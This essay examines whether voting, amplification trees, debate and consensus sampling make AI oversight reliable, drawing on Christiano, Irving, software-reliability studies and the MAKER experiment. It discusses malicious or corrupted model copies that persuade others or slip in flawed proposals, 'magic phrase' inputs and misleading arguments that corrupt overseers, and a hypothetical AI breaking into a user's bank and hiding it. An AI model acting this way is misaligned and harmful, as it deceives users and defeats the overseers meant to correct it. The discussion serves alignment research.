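A gate outputs a yes or a no, and two gates that work correctly agree, whereas an overseer writes a paragraph. In his 2016 essay on reliability, Christiano gave three reasons why this makes his scheme harder than repeating a computation and taking a vote: good answers may differ, the copies need roughly equal abilities, and arguing leaves each copy less time to think.

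### When good answers differ

Christiano imagines a question with 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. Each copy of the overseer picks one at random, so a single copy gives the bad answer 1% of the time. If there were only one good answer, and each copy gave it 99% of the time, a majority vote among three copies would cut the failure rate to 0.03%. With 99 good answers, the three copies will usually give three different answers, each with one vote. Adding more copies doesn't help, because all 100 answers are still equally likely to win, so the bad one wins 1% of the time.

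Voting does harm if the copies give the bad answer slightly more often than any single good answer. Suppose each copy gives the bad answer 2% of the time and spreads the other 98% evenly over the good answers, at just under 1% each. Among 10,000 copies, the bad answer gets about 200 votes and the most popular good answer about 125. The bad answer wins almost every time, although 98% of the copies gave a good one.

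The copies have to recognise good answers that they wouldn't have given themselves, because counting identical answers isn't enough. Christiano's vote uses approvals for this purpose. He wrote that if the copies can't recognise such answers, nothing can bring the failure rate below 1%.

Language models allow another kind of test, because a model can calculate how likely it was to write any given text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this to combine k models, some of which may be malicious. Their method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability that each model gives it. If at least s of the models should be safe, the method accepts the answer with probability

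(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

and otherwise draws again. After R failed rounds it gives no answer.

If two of three models choose evenly among the same 100 good answers and the third always gives a bad one, the method with s = 2 never accepts the bad answer, because neither good model would have written it. It accepts good answers 75% of the time, so each round succeeds half the time, and ten rounds all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. If the good models share only ten of their 100 answers, each round succeeds 5% of the time, and ten rounds end without an answer in 60% of cases. More rounds would make an answer more likely, but they weaken the guarantee, which limits the risk over R rounds to R times the average risk of the s safest models.

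Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap very little. Uncorrupted copies of one model would overlap completely, but the method would then accept any bad answer those copies sometimes give, including the one in Christiano's example. It therefore protects against a corrupted copy but not against a flaw in the uncorrupted ones. Human overseers can't use the method because people don't know the probability that they would have written a particular paragraph.

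Christiano's copies would instead talk until they agreed. The model Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use doesn't cover such conversations, because the messages in a debate are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

### The number of possible answers

Having more possible answers also helps, because copies that go wrong are less likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) studied this in software that runs several separately written versions of a program and compares their outputs. Earlier models of such software had treated agreement as proof of correctness, but when only two outputs are possible, all the wrong versions agree with each other.

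McAllister and his co-authors assumed that one of r possible outputs is right, that versions fail independently, and that a version that fails is equally likely to give any of the wrong outputs. In a *plurality* vote, the most common output wins even without a majority. Under these assumptions, adding versions helps if each is right more than 1/r of the time. The table applies their model to fifteen versions that are each right 40% of the time.

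| Possible answers | Chance that a plurality vote is right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 53% |
| So many that wrong answers never match | 99.5% |

The benefit disappears when every version that fails gives the same wrong answer. The vote is then right 21% of the time, however many answers are possible. McAllister and colleagues also simulated five versions that are each right 95% of the time. If the failures are spread evenly across three wrong outputs, a plurality vote fails about 5 times in 10,000. (They print a reliability of 0.99994, but a direct calculation gives 0.99947.) If there are ten wrong outputs and one accounts for 99.91% of the failures, the vote fails about 12 times in 10,000, the same as if only two outputs were possible.

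Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed for a reliable vote grows only logarithmically with the number of possible wrong answers, provided that the right answer is more likely than each wrong one by a fixed margin. An overseer who is right 25% of the time has a margin of 20 percentage points if no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. At that margin, a million-step chain needs about 920 attempts per step for a 99% chance of success if each step has one possible wrong answer, and about 1,270 if each step has a thousand.

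Whether errors stay scattered depends on the agents, and counting votes can't determine it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a voting system for language models, assumes that agents that err don't systematically converge on one wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) addresses the case where they do, which it calls "confabulation consensus". Its method finds the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and has a model judge the evidence for each branch. The model is still given the number of agents supporting each branch, which could influence its judgment.

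Noisy gates also benefit from a larger choice of values, but only under some conditions. Tan and colleagues studied gates whose signals take q values and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. As the number of inputs grows, the threshold approaches (q−1)/q, which is 50% for two values and 90% for ten. A gate can be wrong nearly 90% of the time because the right value is still the most common one. For gates with only three inputs and prime q, reliable computation from signals barely better than chance is possible up to an error rate of

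(q−1)/(q(q+1)).

This limit is 1/6 for two values and for three, but it falls to 13% for five and just under 1% for 101. With many values, three weak signals rarely include a matching pair, so the vote has little to amplify. If the signals are mostly right to begin with, three-input voting works up to 1/6 with two values and 2/11 with three, and the limit approaches 1/5 as the number of values grows. With three copies per question, having many possible answers therefore helps overseers who are usually right and hurts those who are mostly guessing.

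The easiest questions to vote on, such as how many grams of salt dissolve in a litre of water, have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If the overseer asks only whether salt or sugar is more soluble, copies that err will all give the same wrong answer. If she asks how a city should redesign its buses, even the good answers will differ. MAKER, a system that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite for completing a million-step task without an observed error, counts only answers that match exactly. This works when each step has one right move. Christiano designed the tree for tasks like planning a transit system, where many questions are more like the one about buses.

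### Balanced abilities

In a circuit, a component that is more reliable than the others still gets only one vote, so a majority vote can fail more often than the best component would alone. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions with an average reliability of 95%. The best version failed once in 100,000 runs, while a majority vote among the five failed about once in 2,100.

In a discussion, the most capable member can also change how the others vote, so Christiano assumed that a corrupted copy is no more capable than the good ones. The assumption seems safe for copies of one person, but less so for models that imitate her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that exact imitation takes more ability than the person has. A program that plays Go indistinguishably from a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him. Christiano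 agreed, and said that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. But even a fairly good imitator might be more capable than the person it imitates. If it stops imitating her, it could argue with its full ability, while the other copies still argue only as well as she would.

A larger group can make this worse. Suppose the good copies approve all of each other's proposals, so that the proposals tie and a corrupted copy's single approval decides the winner. Suppose also that 1% of the good copies' proposals contain a flaw that only the corrupted copy can see. The corrupted copy can then pick a flawed proposal 2% of the time if there are two good copies, and 18% of the time if there are twenty.

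Consensus sampling avoids persuasion because the models never talk to each other. A malicious model, however clever, can only get an answer accepted if enough other models might have written it. The same test also rejects a brilliant answer that only one honest model would have written. Kalai and his co-authors accept this because an answer that only one model would write might come from a malicious model.

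### Thinking time and shared plans

An overseer who loses thinking time to arguments over proposals could split her question into smaller parts, but there may be a limit to how small the parts can get. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether someone could solve a textbook maths problem in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and each have only fifteen minutes with the book. Christiano left open whether anything could make up for the time lost to arguments.

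When a task takes several decisions, a private plan can undo the benefit of voting. Suppose three copies are designing a transit system and must first decide which strip of land to buy. One copy has a tram in mind, another a busway and the third an underground line. They vote for the strip that suits the tram, and now only the first copy knows how the plan was supposed to continue.

If three copies each fail 1% of the time at each of twenty decisions, and a vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail, the series fails about 0.6% of the time. If the copy with the plan decides alone after the first vote, the series fails 17% of the time, even if the later votes still take place, because those votes add no redundancy.

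Christiano thought that all three copies didn't need to share a plan. It would be enough if any two could share one, as long as the third could judge between them if one failed later. Sharing a plan isn't a problem for a computer, because its memory consists of bits and it can vote on them as easily as on its outputs. A planner has to put her plan into words before anyone else can check or continue it, which takes time, and she may not be able to explain everything she knows.

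### Who designs the tree?

Von Neumann's redundancy protects a network from faulty gates but not from a faulty design. In a deliberation tree, the overseers design the network as they go, by deciding how to split each question. Even if every call worked perfectly, a bad split could still lead the tree to a wrong answer.

OpenAI says the scheme assumes that a person who sees one piece of a task can identify the smaller pieces it consists of. In its example, an overseer splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. If she leaves out the last part, every copy below her can answer correctly and the tree will still miss an attack that uses both. Voting on the answers can't fix this, because nobody asked about the interaction. Voting on the split would catch an occasional lapse, but not a gap in the overseer's knowledge.

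One estimate, based on 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems with labelled coordination failures, is that about one brief in sixteen (6.1%) goes off target when AI agents delegate work. At that rate, 31% of the questions at the bottom of a six-level tree would have at least one misdirected brief on the path from the root. The rate is also well above the 3.3% threshold for a tree with ten subquestions per question. But the estimate is probably too high, because runs that go wrong tend to produce extra briefs. It also depends mainly on two of the five systems, since the number of briefs hardly varied in the others.

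Findings also get lost on the way up. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it only 57% of the time, although some of the omitted results may not have been worth mentioning. Combining both losses, He calculates that two tiers of agents keep 54% of what a single agent would, and four tiers keep 15%.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Yudkowsky doubted that helpful overseers would make a helpful tree, even if none of them ever failed. If kind people carry out the steps of a computer program without knowing what it does, their kindness doesn't affect the result. He compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who speaks only English follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The room as a whole might understand Chinese although the man doesn't, and a tree might likewise pursue aims that none of its overseers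 understand.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. In this example, each copy works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such copies would invent the method unless they were carrying out the steps of a smarter program they didn't understand. Nobody in the tree could then tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

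Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that every system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning overseers could introduce it by accident. He thought the real disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be broken into parts that people understand, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

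Christiano had also described how a tree could go wrong even if every call worked correctly. An overseer asks one copy to describe what the user values, then asks another which action is best according to those values. If the description contains a mistake, the best action may be one that stops the user from correcting the mistake. The second copy has answered its question correctly, so a vote among copies would confirm the answer. Christiano later suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which leaves a reason to check with the user.

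Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, worried that splitting a task could throw away understanding that the overseer already has. A skilled translator can't explain much of what she knows about a language, and she uses that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence. If each copy sees just a phrase, the knowledge is lost. Christiano accepted worse translations because he wanted each question to be too short and simple to contain an argument that could corrupt the overseer. He hoped the tree could compensate by learning to use outside sources, such as dictionaries.

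The two of them tried this on an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's method was to divide the sentence in two, ask for the plausible meanings of each half, and then ask which combinations made sense. This produced one reading, but he said finding the other would take a much deeper tree, and perhaps a search of a very large database.

Dai expected the same loss to affect how well a tree understands its user. Overseers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. In his example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it breaks into her bank because it doesn't know that she would object. Christiano considered this a lack of competence, and thought a capable system would easily avoid it. In his view, the AI would have stopped trying to help only if it had hidden the break-in because it knew she would object. This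 answers Dai's objection only if the goal is an AI that keeps trying to help. Someone who wants correct answers, as von Neumann did, would still count the break-in as a failure.

Dai also asked how the tree would recover from an overseer's mistake. One suggestion was to have several copies answer the same question in different ways. Dai replied that if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept, every copy that relied on it would be wrong too.

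## What happens when every copy fails on the same question?

If every copy relies on the same mistaken idea, as in Dai's example, asking more copies doesn't help and can make the wrong answer more likely. If each copy gets a question wrong more than half the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong more often than a single copy, and adding more copies pushes the failure rate towards 100%.

| Chance that one copy is wrong | Three copies | Fifteen copies | 101 copies |
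|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.997% | Practically 100% |

An average error rate hides this problem in overseers, as it does in gates. Suppose an overseer is wrong 90% of the time on one question in a hundred, and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Her average error rate is 1%. If that rate applied to every question, a majority vote of three copies would fail 0.03% of the time. It actually fails 0.97% of the time, and a vote of fifteen fails 1% of the time, which is about as often as a single copy does.

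A reader commenting on Christiano's essay about reliability objected that the scheme works only if the chance of failure is small on every input, and that it does harm on questions where the agent usually fails. The reader then realised that Christiano leaves those questions to a separate procedure, security amplification. Christiano distinguishes a rare failure in one copy, which the others can outvote, from an argument that corrupts every copy that reads it.

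### Failures with a common cause

Most real overseers probably have some failures of each kind. Suppose that an overseer fails 1% of the time (ε = 0.01), and that a tenth of her failures have a cause that affects every copy, such as an error in a reference book they all use. Then all copies fail together on 0.1% of questions, and on the rest each copy fails independently about 0.9% of the time. A vote of three fails with probability

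0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012.

| Copies | Failure rate if all failures are independent | Failure rate if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.00100 |

Adding more copies can't bring the failure rate below 0.001. The quantum threshold theorems assume local stochastic noise, which excludes shared failures like these, so the theorems don't apply here.

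A deliberation tree has many questions, and each is another chance to meet one that defeats every copy. If a question does so with probability s, and any wrong answer spoils the result, a tree with N different questions fails with probability at least

1 − (1−s)^N.

This is the formula for a tree without redundancy, with s in place of ε. If overseers fail once in a million calls and share a tenth of their failures, s is one in ten million. The six-level tree of 1.1 million questions then fails at least 10.5% of the time, however often its overseers vote. If all failures were independent, voting at two of the levels would reduce the failure rate to 0.0011%.

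A five-level tree with no voting also fails 10.5% of the time, so redundancy here offsets only one level of depth. It would offset two levels if only one failure in a hundred were shared. Each further level requires shared failures to be ten times rarer, so there is no error threshold for shared failures.

This calculation assumes that no overseer catches the wrong answer as it moves up the tree. But an overseer higher in the tree is answering a different question, so she may notice an error that every copy below her made, unless the same blind spot affects her question too.

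### Do independent authors make the same mistakes?

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, the method of voting among separately written programs. McAllister and colleagues modelled this method, assuming that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

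Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. After an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

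But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them. More than one programmer remembered that this angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

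Different mistakes could also make programs fail together. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs that caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs were difficult in a way that exposed several kinds of mistake. Copies of an overseer might likewise fail on the same hard question for different reasons.

Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on 700 inputs in a million, while a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. In the common-cause model, a vote of three would fail on about 40 inputs in a million if 6% of failures were shared.

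Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, argued that more disciplined development would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their critics' experiments hadn't tested independence. A NASA-led group had since tested it with twenty other programs and also found that failures weren't independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

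The experiment also gives some support to voting. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every one of the million inputs. But a different student wrote each program, whereas copies of one overseer are more like 27 runs of a single program, which would repeat its mistake 27 times. Random variation makes copies of a language model less alike than that, but they still have much more in common than the students did.

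N-version programming has recently become cheap enough to try again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions of a program. However, if one model writes all the versions, they have the same author.

### Do human evaluators share their errors?

People can also reach the same wrong conclusion because they start from the same wrong answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about twenty minutes researching the question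 online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

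How confident people were in the right answer depended much more on the question than on the person. On the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. If someone gives the right answer a probability of 75%, they would give it 56% on a question one standard deviation harder. A person one standard deviation less accurate would still give it 69% on the original question. Asking someone else therefore helps little if the question itself is misleading.

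An overseer who reads a sub-answer before checking it is in a similar position to these participants, and if three copies read the same wrong answer first, it is a common cause of error for all three. The copies could instead answer the question themselves before seeing the proposed answer, or they could be shown arguments for both sides. The extended 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier experiment with 192 people, in which participants who first read arguments for both answers did better on questions that the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't seen the arguments, but the study didn't establish an overall benefit.

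These experiments don't show how often most participants got the same question wrong, which determines whether a vote fails. The participants also had no expertise in these fields, and Recchia and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about more sophisticated forms of oversight.

### Shared failures between AI copies

Copies of an AI model may share even more of their failures than people do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* attributes this to their shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training process. Training can also select for errors that human reviewers miss. If reviewers reward work that looks correct to them, most of the remaining errors will be ones they can't see, and a second reviewer with the same blind spot will miss them too.

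The paper applies this to a body of research on whether a new AI system is safe. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding the system safe. If those errors are independent, all ten studies are wrong about once in ten million times. If half of each study's risk comes from one assumption they all make, they are all wrong at least 10% of the time. Whoever combines the studies has to know which assumptions they share, and nobody may have noticed some of them. The paper argues that such correlations are likely but doesn't measure them.

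### Security amplification

Christiano proposed *security amplification* to deal with systematic failures. It aims to make it harder to find a question on which the system consistently fails. He cared more about how hard these questions are to find than how many exist, because if finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will come across one in practice.

His idea relies on splitting questions. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts an overseer, and k₀ the complexity of the most basic questions, which the tree can't split any further. He hopes that

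k_A > k₀.

If this holds, then whenever a question is complex enough to corrupt an overseer, the tree can break it into pieces that are too simple to do so. An attacker then needs a more complex question to corrupt the group than to corrupt one overseer. Replacing each member of the group with a group of its own means the attacker needs a still more complex question, and after enough rounds no feasible attack is left.

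This is also a threshold, but on the complexity of questions rather than the rate of errors. If k_A is below k₀, some question that an overseer has to answer without splitting it up may corrupt her and every other copy that receives it.

Christiano measured complexity by how unlikely he would be to come up with a question if someone asked him for a random one. If μ(Q) is the probability that he would pick question Q, its complexity in bits is

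k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question he would pick once in a thousand times has a complexity of about ten bits, and one he would pick once in a billion times has about thirty. Half the time, he imagines picking a random question and then choosing one of its N subquestions. The probability of picking a particular subquestion Q′ is therefore at least

(total probability of the questions that lead to Q′) / 2N.

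So Q′ is simpler than the original question Q if Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of that total. This means someone who sees only the subquestion must have little chance of guessing which question it came from. With ten subquestions, that chance has to be below 5%. "When did this event happen?" is a good subquestion by this standard, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure this definition of complexity wasn't right and expected to find a better one.

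He also guessed where k_A might lie. He was fairly confident that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) wouldn't include one that corrupts a careful overseer. He wouldn't have trusted that claim for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), and he didn't know where in between the danger begins. He wrote that splitting questions this finely would in effect leave an overseer who can answer only the billion most common ones. That puts k₀ at around 30 bits, slightly beyond the range he was confident about.

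An overseer this limited might be too weak to build on. Christiano accepted that she would translate badly, but he didn't know whether enough copies of her could still reason about anything at all.

### Meta-execution

*Meta-execution* is the splitting procedure Christiano proposed. An overseer sees a whole question only if it is very short. Otherwise she sees a short message, such as "Which of [red] and [blue] is larger?", in which the bracketed terms are pointers to other messages or copies. She can open a pointer, start a new copy, send a copy a message, or reply. To judge an argument, she might ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without reading the full text of any of them.

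Christiano's first test case is a "magic phrase". Suppose an overseer fails whenever she reads the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. Security amplification has to protect her without relying on the defenders to discover the phrase, because an attacker may be smarter than they are.

In meta-execution, one copy receives a sentence as a list of words. Each word is a pointer to a copy that has seen only that word and can answer questions about it. The first copy turns the list into a description of the sentence's meaning, such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]". Another pointer leads to an explanation that [y] means not doing [z], and a further one leads to an explanation of [z]. The tree can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading its words together.

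The phrase might still turn up while the copies write to each other. Christiano has them vary their wording at random so that an attacker can't force them to produce it. Separate attempts then fail independently, so if the phrase appears by chance in 1% of attempts, a majority vote of three attempts reduces the failure rate to 0.03%. The splitting and random wording turn a systematic failure into a random one, which voting can correct.

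A misleading argument is harder to defend against, because overseers in the tree must eventually judge whether it is sound. Christiano hoped that they could judge its steps in a more abstract form, without relying on their reaction to the whole. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces an overseer and also looks sound in the abstract form, in an abstract description of how the overseers judged that form, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a *fixed point*. If one exists, attacking the system is no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds are added. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that such an argument would deserve to be called misleading.

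The procedure also has to stop somewhere, because some intuitions take a person only a few seconds and have no parts she can describe. If one of them is unreliable, an attacker can build an argument that depends on it. Christiano suggested changing the argument around the intuition to see whether the answer stays the same, but this won't help if the intuition is wrong in every version.

Another reader worried that an attacker could control the tree's result even if each copy carried out only a harmless step. Meta-execution is general enough to run any computer program, so the attacker could send it a question that works as a program. William Saunders added that copies who see only fragments may be less able to notice such an attack, so protecting each copy could make the whole tree less safe.

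Christiano later added a note to his 2016 essay saying that he still considered the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

### Letting a debater overrule human answers

Another approach is to accept that people will be wrong on some questions and limit the damage. Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to do this in 2025 for *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a human judges. In theoretical models of debate, the argument stands in for a large tree of reasoning with human answers at the bottom. The tree is too large to evaluate in full, so the debaters argue only about the parts they disagree on.

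In Irving's protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

Suppose Alice claims that a tram would cost less than an underground line, and her whole case depends on one human judgement about the price of tunnelling. Bob overrules that judgement and wins. To beat him, Alice needs arguments that rest on different questions, and enough of them that Bob can't overrule them all. Copies of one answer wouldn't help, because Bob's choice applies every time the question comes up.

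Unlike the adversary in the quantum threshold theorems, Bob also chooses which parts fail. An argument that holds against Bob would therefore also hold under systematic errors, as long as they affect at most a fraction ε of questions.

That fraction depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily face from the questions that debates produce once the debaters have learned to play well, which could be very strange. Good performance on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. Suppose debates always lead to a type of question that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary questions, and people get every question of this type wrong. If they make no other errors, they are right on 99.99% of ordinary questions but wrong in every debate.

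Irving's rule could protect such a debate by letting Bob overrule one in 10,000 ordinary questions. But Bob could then overrule every human answer the debate reaches, including any correct ones, so Alice could never win. A reader raised a similar problem in the comments, about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of those one could ask about programs, so Bob can overrule all of them.

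The alternative is to apply the limit to the questions that debates produce. If ε is 1%, Bob can overrule only one in a hundred of those, and Alice has a chance. Developers can also identify these questions by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the full range of ordinary questions. But the protocol then requires people to be right on 99% of the strange questions, and in the example above they are right on none. The limit on human error remains an assumption whichever way Irving measures the fraction.

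Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking him about each question as it arises. The organisers can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he isn't overruling too many answers. But Cliff may have to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins. Irving was also unsure how well the protocol would work with debaters of limited ability.

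### Replacing a bad question with random ones

For some mathematical problems, *random self-reduction* can avoid bad inputs without knowing which they are. It replaces the original question with random questions of the same kind and works out the original answer from the answers to those.

Suppose that a program is supposed to multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. It always gives the wrong answer for 23 and is right for the other 100 possible inputs. Running it again on 23, or taking a vote among a thousand copies, gives the same wrong answer. Instead, pick a random number r from 0 to 100 and use the fact that

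f(23) = f(23 + r) − f(r),

where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. If r is 58, the program has to calculate f(81), which is 62, and f(58), which is 2. The difference is 60, the correct value for 23.

This method fails only if one of the two new inputs is 23, which has a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. Choosing a new r for each attempt makes the attempts independent, so voting works again and can recover f(23) from the program's other answers, even though the program always fails on 23. A majority of three attempts is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and a majority of fifteen is wrong less than once in a billion times.

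More generally, if the program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each attempt fails with probability at most 2ε, whatever the original input. The same idea works for polynomials. To find the value of a polynomial of degree d at a given point, one can calculate its values at d + 1 other points on a random line through that point and use them to work out the missing value. Each of those points is random on its own, so the attempt fails with probability at most (d+1)ε.

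Random self-reduction also avoids the problem with Irving's two sets of questions. Each number it sends to the program is equally likely to be any of the 101 possible inputs, so an error rate measured over all inputs also applies to the inputs the method uses. An attacker who knows the program fails on 23 gains nothing by asking about 23.

An overseer can answer some questions by asking two random ones and subtracting one answer from the other, because a formula connects the answers. A question about whether a city should build a tram has no such formula. Splitting it into subquestions replaces it with different questions, but they still depend on the original, so an attacker who chooses the original can influence them.

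The random wording in meta-execution comes closest to this method. It can help an overseer who fails on a particular phrase, because the same meaning can be expressed in many ways. But if she misunderstands the subject, she is likely to give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

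## What have experiments with voting and with trees shown?

Voting after every step has let a language model complete more than a million steps in a row without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MAKER system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

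MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The call receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes to the next call. For each move, MAKER keeps sampling responses until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards responses that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, with k set to 3, MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right.

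The chance of success follows from a short argument. Suppose that responses are independent, that each is right with probability p, and that all the wrong responses to a step agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely. A step therefore succeeds with probability

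1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k),

and the whole task succeeds with that probability raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required (k) | Success on the whole task at p = 0.99 | Success on the whole task at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

GPT-4.1 mini's short responses were wrong roughly once in a thousand times, so a lead of three votes was enough. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would need a lead of eight to finish the task 98% of the time. The formula's threshold is p = 1/2, where p is the probability that a response is correct. Above that threshold, a task of any length can be finished reliably if the lead is large enough, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

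The method depends on giving each call a very small part of the task. If a single call made 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, only about one response in 23,000 would get every move right. The right answer could still win the vote, because the wrong answers would nearly all differ from one another, but each move would take about 23,000 times as much computation. Lyons and Vanderkulk's tripled computers needed small modules for a similar reason.

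### Shared errors in the million-step run

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if a tenth of all errors had a cause that affected both runs, the runs would have no errors in common about a third of the time.

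The full run was large enough to reveal shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two responses would both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps when they kept the long responses and repaired the badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. These responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but doing so removed some of the errors that tended to occur on the same steps.

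Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Many responses mistook the first number in the list for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the peg, which is illegal because the top disk was actually disk 2. Some of these responses added disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. MAKER counts only exact matches, so the votes for this mistake were split between two answers.

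The right answer won, and its lead kept growing as the researchers drew more samples. It might lose on a step where most responses share one wrong answer, but the perfect run suggests that such steps are very rare in this puzzle. If votes failed on three steps in a million, a run without errors would happen only about 4% of the time. But every step is a disk move, so the failure rate here is little evidence about the rate on other questions. For steps like number 10,241, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, which resembles the random wording in Christiano's meta-execution.

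### What MAKER was given

The prompt contained a complete strategy for the puzzle. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every second turn, and on the other turns make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The researchers decided in advance that each step would be one move, and the strategy allows exactly one right move at each step. They acknowledge that a short computer program could follow the same instructions, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether it can come up with one.

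So MAKER avoids most of the difficulties that come with answers in words, because it never has to split a question, judge between two good answers or combine ten different ones. Its calls form a chain in which each passes a position to the next, with a vote at every step to correct errors. This makes it more like a row of von Neumann's gates with a restoring stage after each one than like a team planning a transit system.

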